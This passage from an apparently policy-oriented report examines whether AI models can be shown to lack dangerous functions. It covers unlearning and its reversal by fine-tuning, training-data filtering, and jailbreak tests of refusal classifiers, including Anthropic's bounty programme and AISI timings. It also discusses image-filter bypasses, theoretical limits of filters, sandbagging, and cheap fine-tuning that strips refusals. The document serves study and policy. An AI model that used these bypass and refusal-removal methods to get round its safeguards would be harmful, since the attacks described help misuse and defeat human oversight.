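An error at any step can undermine the conclusion. The provider might define the threat too narrowly, for instance by assuming that an attacker will use the model alone when other software could do the parts the model does poorly. The proxy tasks might also be unnecessary for the attack. A model that can't write an exploit from scratch may still get into a network by guessing passwords, so failing an exploit-writing test would prove little.

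More often, the argument fails because the model passes the proxy tasks. Before Zero Energy, AISI had a simpler range called The Last Ones, which simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. After that, nobody could cite failure on an easier network as evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't break into a well-defended one, though the result didn't prove that it could. The provider then needs a harder proxy, and testers may have to spend months building it, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

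A test with only two outcomes makes it hard to judge how far a model is from succeeding. Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, but it could have been close to succeeding or very far away. A set of tasks of increasing difficulty is more useful. Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges, which showed that it already had substantial hacking skills, so a cautious regulator would not have assumed that it was far from succeeding.

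### Where tests do support inability

The argument works best for a model whose abilities are far below what the forbidden function requires. Suppose a small language model that runs on a phone can't write a correct 20-line program. If skilled testers remove its refusal training, fine-tune it on good examples and still get no working code, they have strong grounds to conclude that it can't discover and exploit an unknown flaw in a modern browser. Sandbagging is a less plausible explanation if the model fails at every related task, including harmless ones it has no apparent reason to avoid. The tests still don't rule out success with a larger budget than the testers had.

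Astra solved far more of Irregular's challenges than Sol, but neither model solved any in the Elite category. The Elite result is reasonable evidence that Astra could not reliably do such tasks under those test conditions, but it would be weak support for a permanent exemption from a law, because the scores changed so much between two versions.

Sometimes a system's design proves that it lacks a function, without any testing. A program that reads X-rays and can output only one of 20 diagnoses cannot write an exploit, whatever its weights encode. Such an easy proof is seldom possible for general-purpose models because they produce open-ended text, pictures or actions. The *Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that, in general, current tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". This is a sensible description of capable general-purpose models, but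 "general" allows for exceptions such as the phone model and the X-ray program.

### Developers stop claiming inability

The leading developers have increasingly had to give up the inability argument for their best models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Schulz attributes the decision to the model's increased capabilities related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed its danger threshold. It applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5, which came with monitors that could withhold or interrupt harmful biological and chemical answers.

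A developer that can't rule out an ability needs to argue instead that the system would be prevented from causing a catastrophe even if it had the ability. Schulz calls this argument a control safety case. The evidence for it has to come from tests of the filters, access rules and monitoring around the model.

OpenAI went through the same sequence with Astra in 2026. Its rules define a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" and expanded its testing of the safeguards. By November it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI's results supported that rating for both Astra models.

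A law that allowed only models incapable of such attacks would therefore prohibit GPT-6.2 Astra, and no further testing by OpenAI could change that.

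## Can a function be removed from a trained model?

If testing can't show that a model lacks a forbidden function, the developer might try to remove it. For example, if a law allowed only models that can't break into well-defended networks, OpenAI could change GPT-6.2 Astra's weights until the ability was gone, or train a new model without it. Researchers have tried both approaches on other models. They usually check the result by retraining the model and measuring how quickly the ability returns.

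Most of these experiments concern knowledge of biology, which is easier to measure than a skill such as hacking. Many use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Its questions are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it performs badly on chosen material and as well as before on everything else. The developer collects a forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set of ordinary text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. It doesn't use the retain set and can wreck the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested gradient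 ascent on the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The model's WMDP-Bio score fell from 83% to 25%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 82% to 28%.

A more careful method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal activations. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. RMU picks one layer and adjusts some of the model's weights to minimise

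L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the hidden state of token t in the model being changed, and h₀(t) is its hidden state in the original model. E is the average over the tokens in each set. The first term pushes the hidden states of forget-set tokens towards c·u, a fixed random direction u scaled by a number c, so the later layers receive noise instead of meaningful input. The second term penalises any change to the hidden states of ordinary text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

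This formula doesn't measure whether the weights still encode the facts, so a small change that scrambles the signal passing through the network can satisfy it.

Some methods called unlearning do not change the model's weights at all. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, describes a family of methods that instead intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting the input or editing activations. A provider that says it has "unlearned" a subject could therefore mean that it has added something close to a filter.

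### What comes back after unlearning

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the organization been founded in 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the correct answer Y should be zero: I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

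Nobody can directly calculate whether unlearning has removed information from a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested it with an attack. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event does not help a model guess the date of another, so any facts it recovered must still have been in its weights. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

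The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35%. Unlearning tests that use made-up facts may therefore overstate how thoroughly a method would remove knowledge from pretraining.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on a similar Llama model. All eight looked successful at first, cutting the WMDP-Bio score from 70% to between 24% and 32%. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for up to 16 steps on up to 128 examples. Every method that had left the model usable lost most of its effect, and the best attacks brought the scores back to between 57% and 71%. For six of the eight methods, a single training step recovered more than 25 percentage points.

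The eighth method, TAR, was designed to resist such tampering, and its score rose only to 36%. But the TAR model could barely write fluently. Its answers to open-ended questions received 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model, so its resistance had little practical value.

Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a technique that reduces how much knowledge comes back, even when the models compared start from equal levels of forgetting. The unlearning in *BLADE* (2026) was still partly reversed when its developers retrained the model on the forget set. Such results depend heavily on the attacker's resources. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses a deliberately limited attack with 50 documents, and notes that a stronger one would recover more from every model it tested.

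The knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. Jin, Ma and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5, which reduced its WMDP-Bio score to 44%. They then trained it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed, and the score rose to 78%. A company that downloaded an unlearned model and adapted it for customer service might restore the forbidden knowledge without noticing.

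The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports earlier researchers' conclusion that unlearning is about as robust as safety fine-tuning, because both mainly obscure knowledge. On this evidence, unlearning usually suppresses a function rather than removing it, even when the model's first test score suggests the knowledge is gone.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject. This requires training a new model, so it does not change one that already exists.

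In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms from papers related to biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version ran a classifier on flagged documents in the final stage and kept those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

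The filtered models scored at chance on a version of WMDP-Bio in which they could not compare the answer options, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. Filtering was also much harder to undo than unlearning. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

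O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They suggest that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, however thorough the filtering is. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read, reason about and apply facts they had not learned in training. An extra safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both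 retrained the model and supplied the text.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a more precise filter that removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The study used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained on document-filtered data matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

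Estimates of how much better filtering is than unlearning vary widely. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as much to undo document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents, and found a gap of more than tenfold. But they compared filtering with different safeguards than Rathi and Radford did, and they measured answers to questions rather than how well the models predicted medical text. A regulator could not base a standard on a single multiplier from these studies.

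### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Filters miss some harmful documents, and a large model may learn from those. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that controls where in the network a model learns each subject. In normal training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies each example's adjustments to the weights by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that depends on the example. A zero stops the example from changing the corresponding weight. A developer can, for example, confine what the model learns about virology to a small part of the network and delete that part after training.

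*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) improved the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers reserved a few components in each layer for biology and set them to zero at the end of training. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's normal performance in biology, the same number as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 13 million for RMU. The researchers expect their model to have the same weakness as a filtered one when a user supplies the missing information.

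The method is less sensitive to labelling errors than filtering, because once the reserved components specialise in a subject, unlabelled examples of that subject tend to change them too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a separate deletable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and with only half of the training data labelled. After deletion, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

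Even 60% is far from ignorance, although much of it probably reflects general skill with language. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and ordinary models grew with model size, up to five billion parameters, and that their own method followed the same trend. But their recovery test used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

These methods require training from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues developed a method called REX for existing models. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX adds new experts, trains the router to send hazardous text to them and lets only those experts learn from it. The developer then deletes them and applies a light round of RMU to clean up what remains. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for three open-weight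 models. "Further training" means training on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| RMU only | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU only, after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| REX, experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| REX, experts deleted and clean-up applied | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
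| REX, experts restored for further training, then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, further training without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

REX's results are best when the developer does all the further training with the new experts in place, because they absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return. Someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts, so the last row is closer to their situation. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, further training without the experts returned the score almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. This suggests ordinary training undid the RMU and left only the effect of the deletion. The training data contained no life-science material, so a deliberate attacker could probably recover more.

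An inspector could confirm within minutes that a published file lacks the extra experts. This would not prove that the model lacks the function, because the scores without clean-up show that much of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the model.

### Copying a model that has unlearned

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has unlearned a subject, its outputs should no longer reveal what its weights still encode about it, so the new model should not learn it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suppressed a language or some arithmetic in a model, then trained a new model with random initial weights to imitate it. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data.

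The student received as many training updates as the original model had in pretraining, so the method takes roughly as much training as starting again. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. The method also depends on how well the first step suppressed the subject, because the student can learn whatever remains of it in the unlearned model's answers.

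### What legitimate users lose

Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so a more thorough removal tends to take more of both. In the REX experiments on Intern-S2, the version that received only RMU scored 86% on MMLU's biology and health subjects, while the version that had also lost its extra experts scored 68%. On all other subjects, the second version scored only one point lower than the first. The additional loss would therefore probably affect mostly people who use the model for biology or medicine.

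Crude filters also remove harmless data. Shilov and colleagues point out that one classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Token filtering removes less harmless data, and Rathi and Radford found only a slight loss in biology when they used it to remove medicine. This precision has limits, though, because anyone who wanted medical advice from their model would have lost the whole function.

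Developers could limit the damage by using REX or the modular methods to produce two versions, a full model for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. Anthropic offers Mythos and Fable in a similar way, but here the weights themselves would differ. Keeping a full version would not satisfy a law that banned the function outright. Localisation also takes more computing power, and Shilov and colleagues estimate that it slowed general learning by 5% to 6%.

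### Image models and concept erasure

For image generators, the equivalent of unlearning is concept erasure, which changes a model so that it no longer produces a concept, such as nudity, when asked. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that bring an erased concept back without changing the model's weights. An automated search adjusts the prompt until the output matches the concept, while keeping the wording innocent enough to pass a filter. One of these attacks, Diff-ZOO, needs only a limited number of queries to the model. Someone with an ordinary account, who could not retrain the model, may therefore be able to recover an erased concept.

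If developers removed every explicit image from the training data, the model would have no stored concept for such a prompt to retrieve. But it might still combine anatomy and faces from separate, innocent pictures, so it could keep the function that the EU's ban on intimate images targets.

Removing faces from the data would not help much either. Users of nudification tools upload a photograph of the victim, so the model receives the face with the request. Similarly, filtered language models could answer biology questions once they had the abstract. A developer could hope to remove only the ability to depict naked bodies at all, but removing that ability would also prevent the medical and consensual images that the EU regulation permits.

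That removal might not last in an open-weight model. The cost of expert biological data may slow someone retraining a filtered language model, but explicit pictures are plentiful online. *Deep Ignorance* tested only text, so its 10,000-step result is weak evidence of how long a filtered image model would resist retraining.

### Removing information and preventing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written for policymakers as well as researchers, explains that removing information from a model is different from preventing it from producing certain outputs. Doing one does not ensure the other. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the information but could still produce the output when someone supplied the missing text. Conversely, a good output filter blocks most of the unwanted output but leaves the information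 in the model.

Legal wording easily blurs the difference between removing a function and suppressing it, because it describes the function by its result. A ban on systems that "can generate" an image sounds like a rule about the model's contents, but its purpose is to stop the image from appearing. The EU's 2026 regulation accepts both data cleaning and output filters as safeguards, which makes sense for a law about outputs. Treating them alike would be a mistake in a law that required the function to be absent, because a provider could then pass an inspection with a low score that disappears after 16 steps of fine-tuning.

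The difference also affects which functions anyone could remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but doubt that it works for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. They point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic material sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Few of the functions that legislatures have banned depend on specialized knowledge such as virology. A model can learn to infer emotions or manipulate people from novels, advice columns and ordinary conversation, and a filter that removed all of these would leave very little to train on.

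### Can interpretability show that a function is absent?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by examining its internals. If they could read a model's knowledge directly, an inspector would not need to rely on failed attempts to draw out that knowledge to show that it was gone.

Probes, the small detectors that read a model's activations, can understate or overstate how much knowledge a model contains. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little of the knowledge that jailbreaks can still extract from models treated with RMU. This is unsurprising, since RMU scrambles the activations that a probe reads. Rathi and Radford found the opposite problem. Their filtered models had little medical knowledge, scoring around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but probes could use the models' activations to separate medical from non-medical words almost as well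 as in an ordinary model.

O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a network. They published their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study the difference. Even if someone found a reliable internal sign of ignorance in those models, an inspector would still need to know that a provider could not produce it by suppressing the knowledge.

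For now, retraining a model gives better evidence of whether a function has been removed than inspecting the model's internals does. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack in 64 of 65 models. A model that resists retraining is therefore likely to resist clever prompts too, unless the prompts supply the missing information. But Deeb and Roger warn that their own test cannot guarantee removal, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

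A useful standard would compare the model with one that never saw the material. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison and found that their model took as long to relearn biology as one trained on strictly filtered data. An inspector could take "removed" to mean that the two models relearn at the same rate, within a stated budget. The comparison requires a second model of similar size trained on filtered data, and Roland and colleagues consider such separate training runs prohibitively expensive for the most advanced models.

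## How well do refusals and filters withstand users who try to get past them?

Developers can rarely remove a function from a general-purpose model without damaging useful ones, so most leave it in place and try to stop users from using it. EU law accepts this approach if the safeguards are adequate. How well these safeguards work depends on who is trying to get past them, how long that person keeps trying and how much they need to obtain.

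### One request, four safeguards

If a user uploads a colleague's photograph to a general-purpose image editor and asks for a nude version, a well-protected service has four chances to stop this.

A classifier, a model trained to sort material into categories, checks the prompt before the main model starts work. It will catch a blunt request but may miss one that is innocently worded or whose parts look harmless separately. If the prompt gets through, the main model may refuse because of its training. But that training used a limited set of examples, so a request unlike any of them may still succeed.

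If the model makes the picture, another classifier can examine it before the user sees it. This check works however the user phrased the request, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Finally, the company can monitor accounts for patterns such as dozens of rejected prompts in an hour. Monitoring often comes too late to stop the first image, and a banned user may open a new account.

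Several layers of safeguards are much better than one only if they fail on different requests. Two filters that each miss 10% of forbidden requests will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) measured this overlap in Anthropic's safeguards. A probe reading the protected model's activations and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

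### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check prompts to Claude and another to check its answers. The second classifier checks each answer as Claude writes it and can stop the answer partway through. Anthropic trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. For example, the list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

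The researchers wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

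None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

This prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The researchers then built a more lenient version that needed less computing power, used it to block information about chemical weapons, and tested it on thousands of automated jailbreak attempts. Against a model with ordinary refusal training, 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, though refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

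The 4,720 hours of human attacks and the low refusal rate therefore belong to different systems. People had not spent that long attacking the version that refused few enough requests for customers to tolerate.

The 86% also depends on the researchers' choice to keep only attempts that worked on a model with no refusal training. They ran another comparison on a random sample of prompts from the human attackers, many of whom had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters. Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of these prompts. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The filters accounted for most of the reduction in both comparisons.

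A programming error explained one report that at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. An inspector who tested only the classifier would have missed it.

### The 2026 version

Further attacks on the 2025 design produced universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report four methods that got the model to answer all the target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The methods took an average of 27 hours to discover. Some attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers, which is a weakness because an answer can look harmless when the filter checks it without the question.

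The new design therefore checks each answer together with its prompt. To save money, a larger classifier checks only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that a probe flags. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. The table compares this production system with the earlier stages of its development. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

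| System | Attack queries | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

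Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions.

Costs fell sharply, and so did refusals, from 0.38% in the original study. The evidence that the production system is the hardest to break is weaker, because it rests on the discovery of a single flaw. If each query had an equal and independent chance of exposing a flaw, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.028 per 1,000 queries, which is above the 2025 design's rate. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the questions and rewards changed during the study.

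Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day refuses 500 of them, though the rate does not show how many of those were harmless. Such refusals probably affect mostly people with legitimate reasons to discuss the subject. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Getting past the filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks, which disguised both the question and the answer, to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% and 49% under the two attacks. A forbidden answer obtained this way may therefore be wrong, and a novice might not notice. The gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

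### How long government experts need

The volunteers in Anthropic's programme were not the strongest attackers available. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme needed substantial effort and automated tools, but found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate design, in which a small classifier passes suspicious traffic to a larger one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that tries to get past safeguards and measures them by how long they take to break. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the team had found jailbreaks for every leading system it tested, and that the time required for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart,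 for certain kinds of malicious request.

These improvements are uneven. According to Davies, breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, while breaking those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. More capable models were not much harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on the safeguards. If so, a provider's excellent results on biological weapons are very weak evidence of how well its filter for intimate images works, since that filter may have received far less attention.

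The 2026 results show no sign that the problem has gone away. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The previous year's figure was seven hours, but the two figures may concern different subjects and methods, so they don't establish a trend.

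The number of hours experts need to get past a system's safeguards is easier to interpret than a claim that the system is "robust", but it measures only how long the first discovery takes. Someone who learns a working method from another person may get past them in minutes. Protection then depends on how quickly the provider notices and fixes the flaw. AISI shares its findings with developers so that they can do this.

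### Image systems

On 30 November 2026, Tech Times reported that attacks got past the safeguards of image generators about 3% to 13% of the time. The study behind the report, *RISE* (2026), used a language model to invent attack strategies and improve them over many rounds. The attacker submitted prompts as a customer would, without access to the generators' internals, and an automated judge assessed the pictures.

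A bypass rate from such a search describes a persistent attacker, not the average customer. Even a low rate gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who made 23 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one forbidden image. At 13%, five attempts would give about the same chance. *RISE* describes the judging of images as noisy, so small differences between systems may mean little. *RISE* also tested generators that work from text, whereas a user of a nudification tool normally supplies a photograph, so the results are only indirect evidence about the function that the EU's ban targets.

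Repairs to image filters can be short-lived too. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard reported that small changes to a widely known prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised pictures. OpenAI, which combines automated moderation with human review, added safeguards against this type of request. The researchers then found other ways round them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). Under the EU's rules, a quick response like OpenAI's would count in a provider's favour, even though it didn't solve the whole problem.

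### Three mathematical results

These repeated failures might result from immature engineering, but three groups of theorists have argued that some are unavoidable. Each argument depends on assumptions that real products may not satisfy.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model whose behaviour is a mixture of a good component and a bad one:

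P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the initial weight of the bad component. The prompt works like evidence about which component is producing the text. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After six such sentences the two components are about equally likely, and after nine the bad one is about 1,000 times as likely as the good one. If the components are distinguishable in this way, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add three sentences in this example.

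Real models limit prompt length, and the necessary prompt might not fit if α is small enough or the components are hard to tell apart. The theorem also proves that such a prompt exists but does not give an attacker a practical way to find it. It covers the model alone, so a separate filter might still reject the prompt or the answer.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge an output by its meaning. Language models can write programs, and by Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Judging outputs by meaning is therefore undecidable in general. The paper adds that a user may be able to assemble a forbidden result from answers that are each permissible, which a filter that checks answers one at a time would miss.

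Undecidability applies to programs with no limit on size or running time. A product that limits both has a finite number of cases, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, although checking every case would be far too slow. The theorem also allows a filter to be right nearly always, or to reject whatever it can't interpret. It matters even less for images, because a filter can examine the finished picture directly.

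In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter with less computing power than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is the most relevant result for commercial filters, which have to be cheap to run. The proof relies on puzzles that take a fixed amount of computation to solve, which is within the model's capacity but beyond the filter's. They also describe a setting in which filtering the outputs is computationally intractable.

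Such models exist, but it doesn't follow that any product on the market is one of them, or that an attacker could exploit the weakness in practice. Cryptographic proofs of this kind describe what happens as problems grow, and do not give a failure rate for a system of a particular size. The theorem about prompts doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. The paper's broader conclusion is that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety without access to its internals. Anthropic's probe has some of that access, but nobody has proved that a probe avoids the problem.

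These results are a good reason to distrust a provider that promises a perfect filter, but they don't show whether a filter stops 50% or 99.99% of actual misuse.

### When an imperfect safeguard is enough

A safeguard can satisfy a law like the EU's and prevent most harm without being perfect. The strength of this argument depends on how many times users must get past the safeguard to cause the harm.

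Filters are strongest against harms that require many separate answers. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model in which making a weapon takes a number of steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for ten steps, and roughly one in 27,000 for 20 steps. A filter that fails 60% of the time at each step could therefore still prevent most such attempts.

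This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they are not if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because a method that works on the first question will probably work on the rest. AISI's results suggest that a skilled team can find such a method in hours or days. If a single success could kill thousands of people, a low average failure rate offers little reassurance. The provider also has to detect the attack before the attacker finishes.

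A single response is enough to produce an intimate image, but the harm is spread over many victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Not all of them would fall under the EU's ban. If users had not kept retrying, a filter that stopped 99.9% of such images would have reduced the total to about 3,000. That would have been a huge improvement for the public, but it would not have helped the people in the remaining images.

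A mediocre filter may also be enough to deter casual users, who made Grok's output so large. Most of them probably wouldn't spend seven hours looking for a jailbreak, but some would try another service, and alternatives are easy to find. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries when the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The researchers tested the sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman so that no real person was harmed. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026) reports that eight of the ten removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

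## Does a ban survive fine-tuning?

Someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove a refusal permanently by changing the weights, instead of searching for a jailbreak prompt that gets round the refusal but leaves the model unchanged. A ban that relies on refusal training therefore depends on controlling who can fine-tune the model.

### Why a little training undoes refusals

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that refusal training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. If the answer opens differently, the model continues much as it would have before refusal training, so further training needs to change very little to remove the refusals.

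*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) traces the weakness to a narrow pathway inside the network that steers harmful requests to a refusal. Even harmless fine-tuning can make refusals collapse quickly, and the collapse is reversible. Both findings fit an older description, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the examples did not cover. By comparison, developers typically use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

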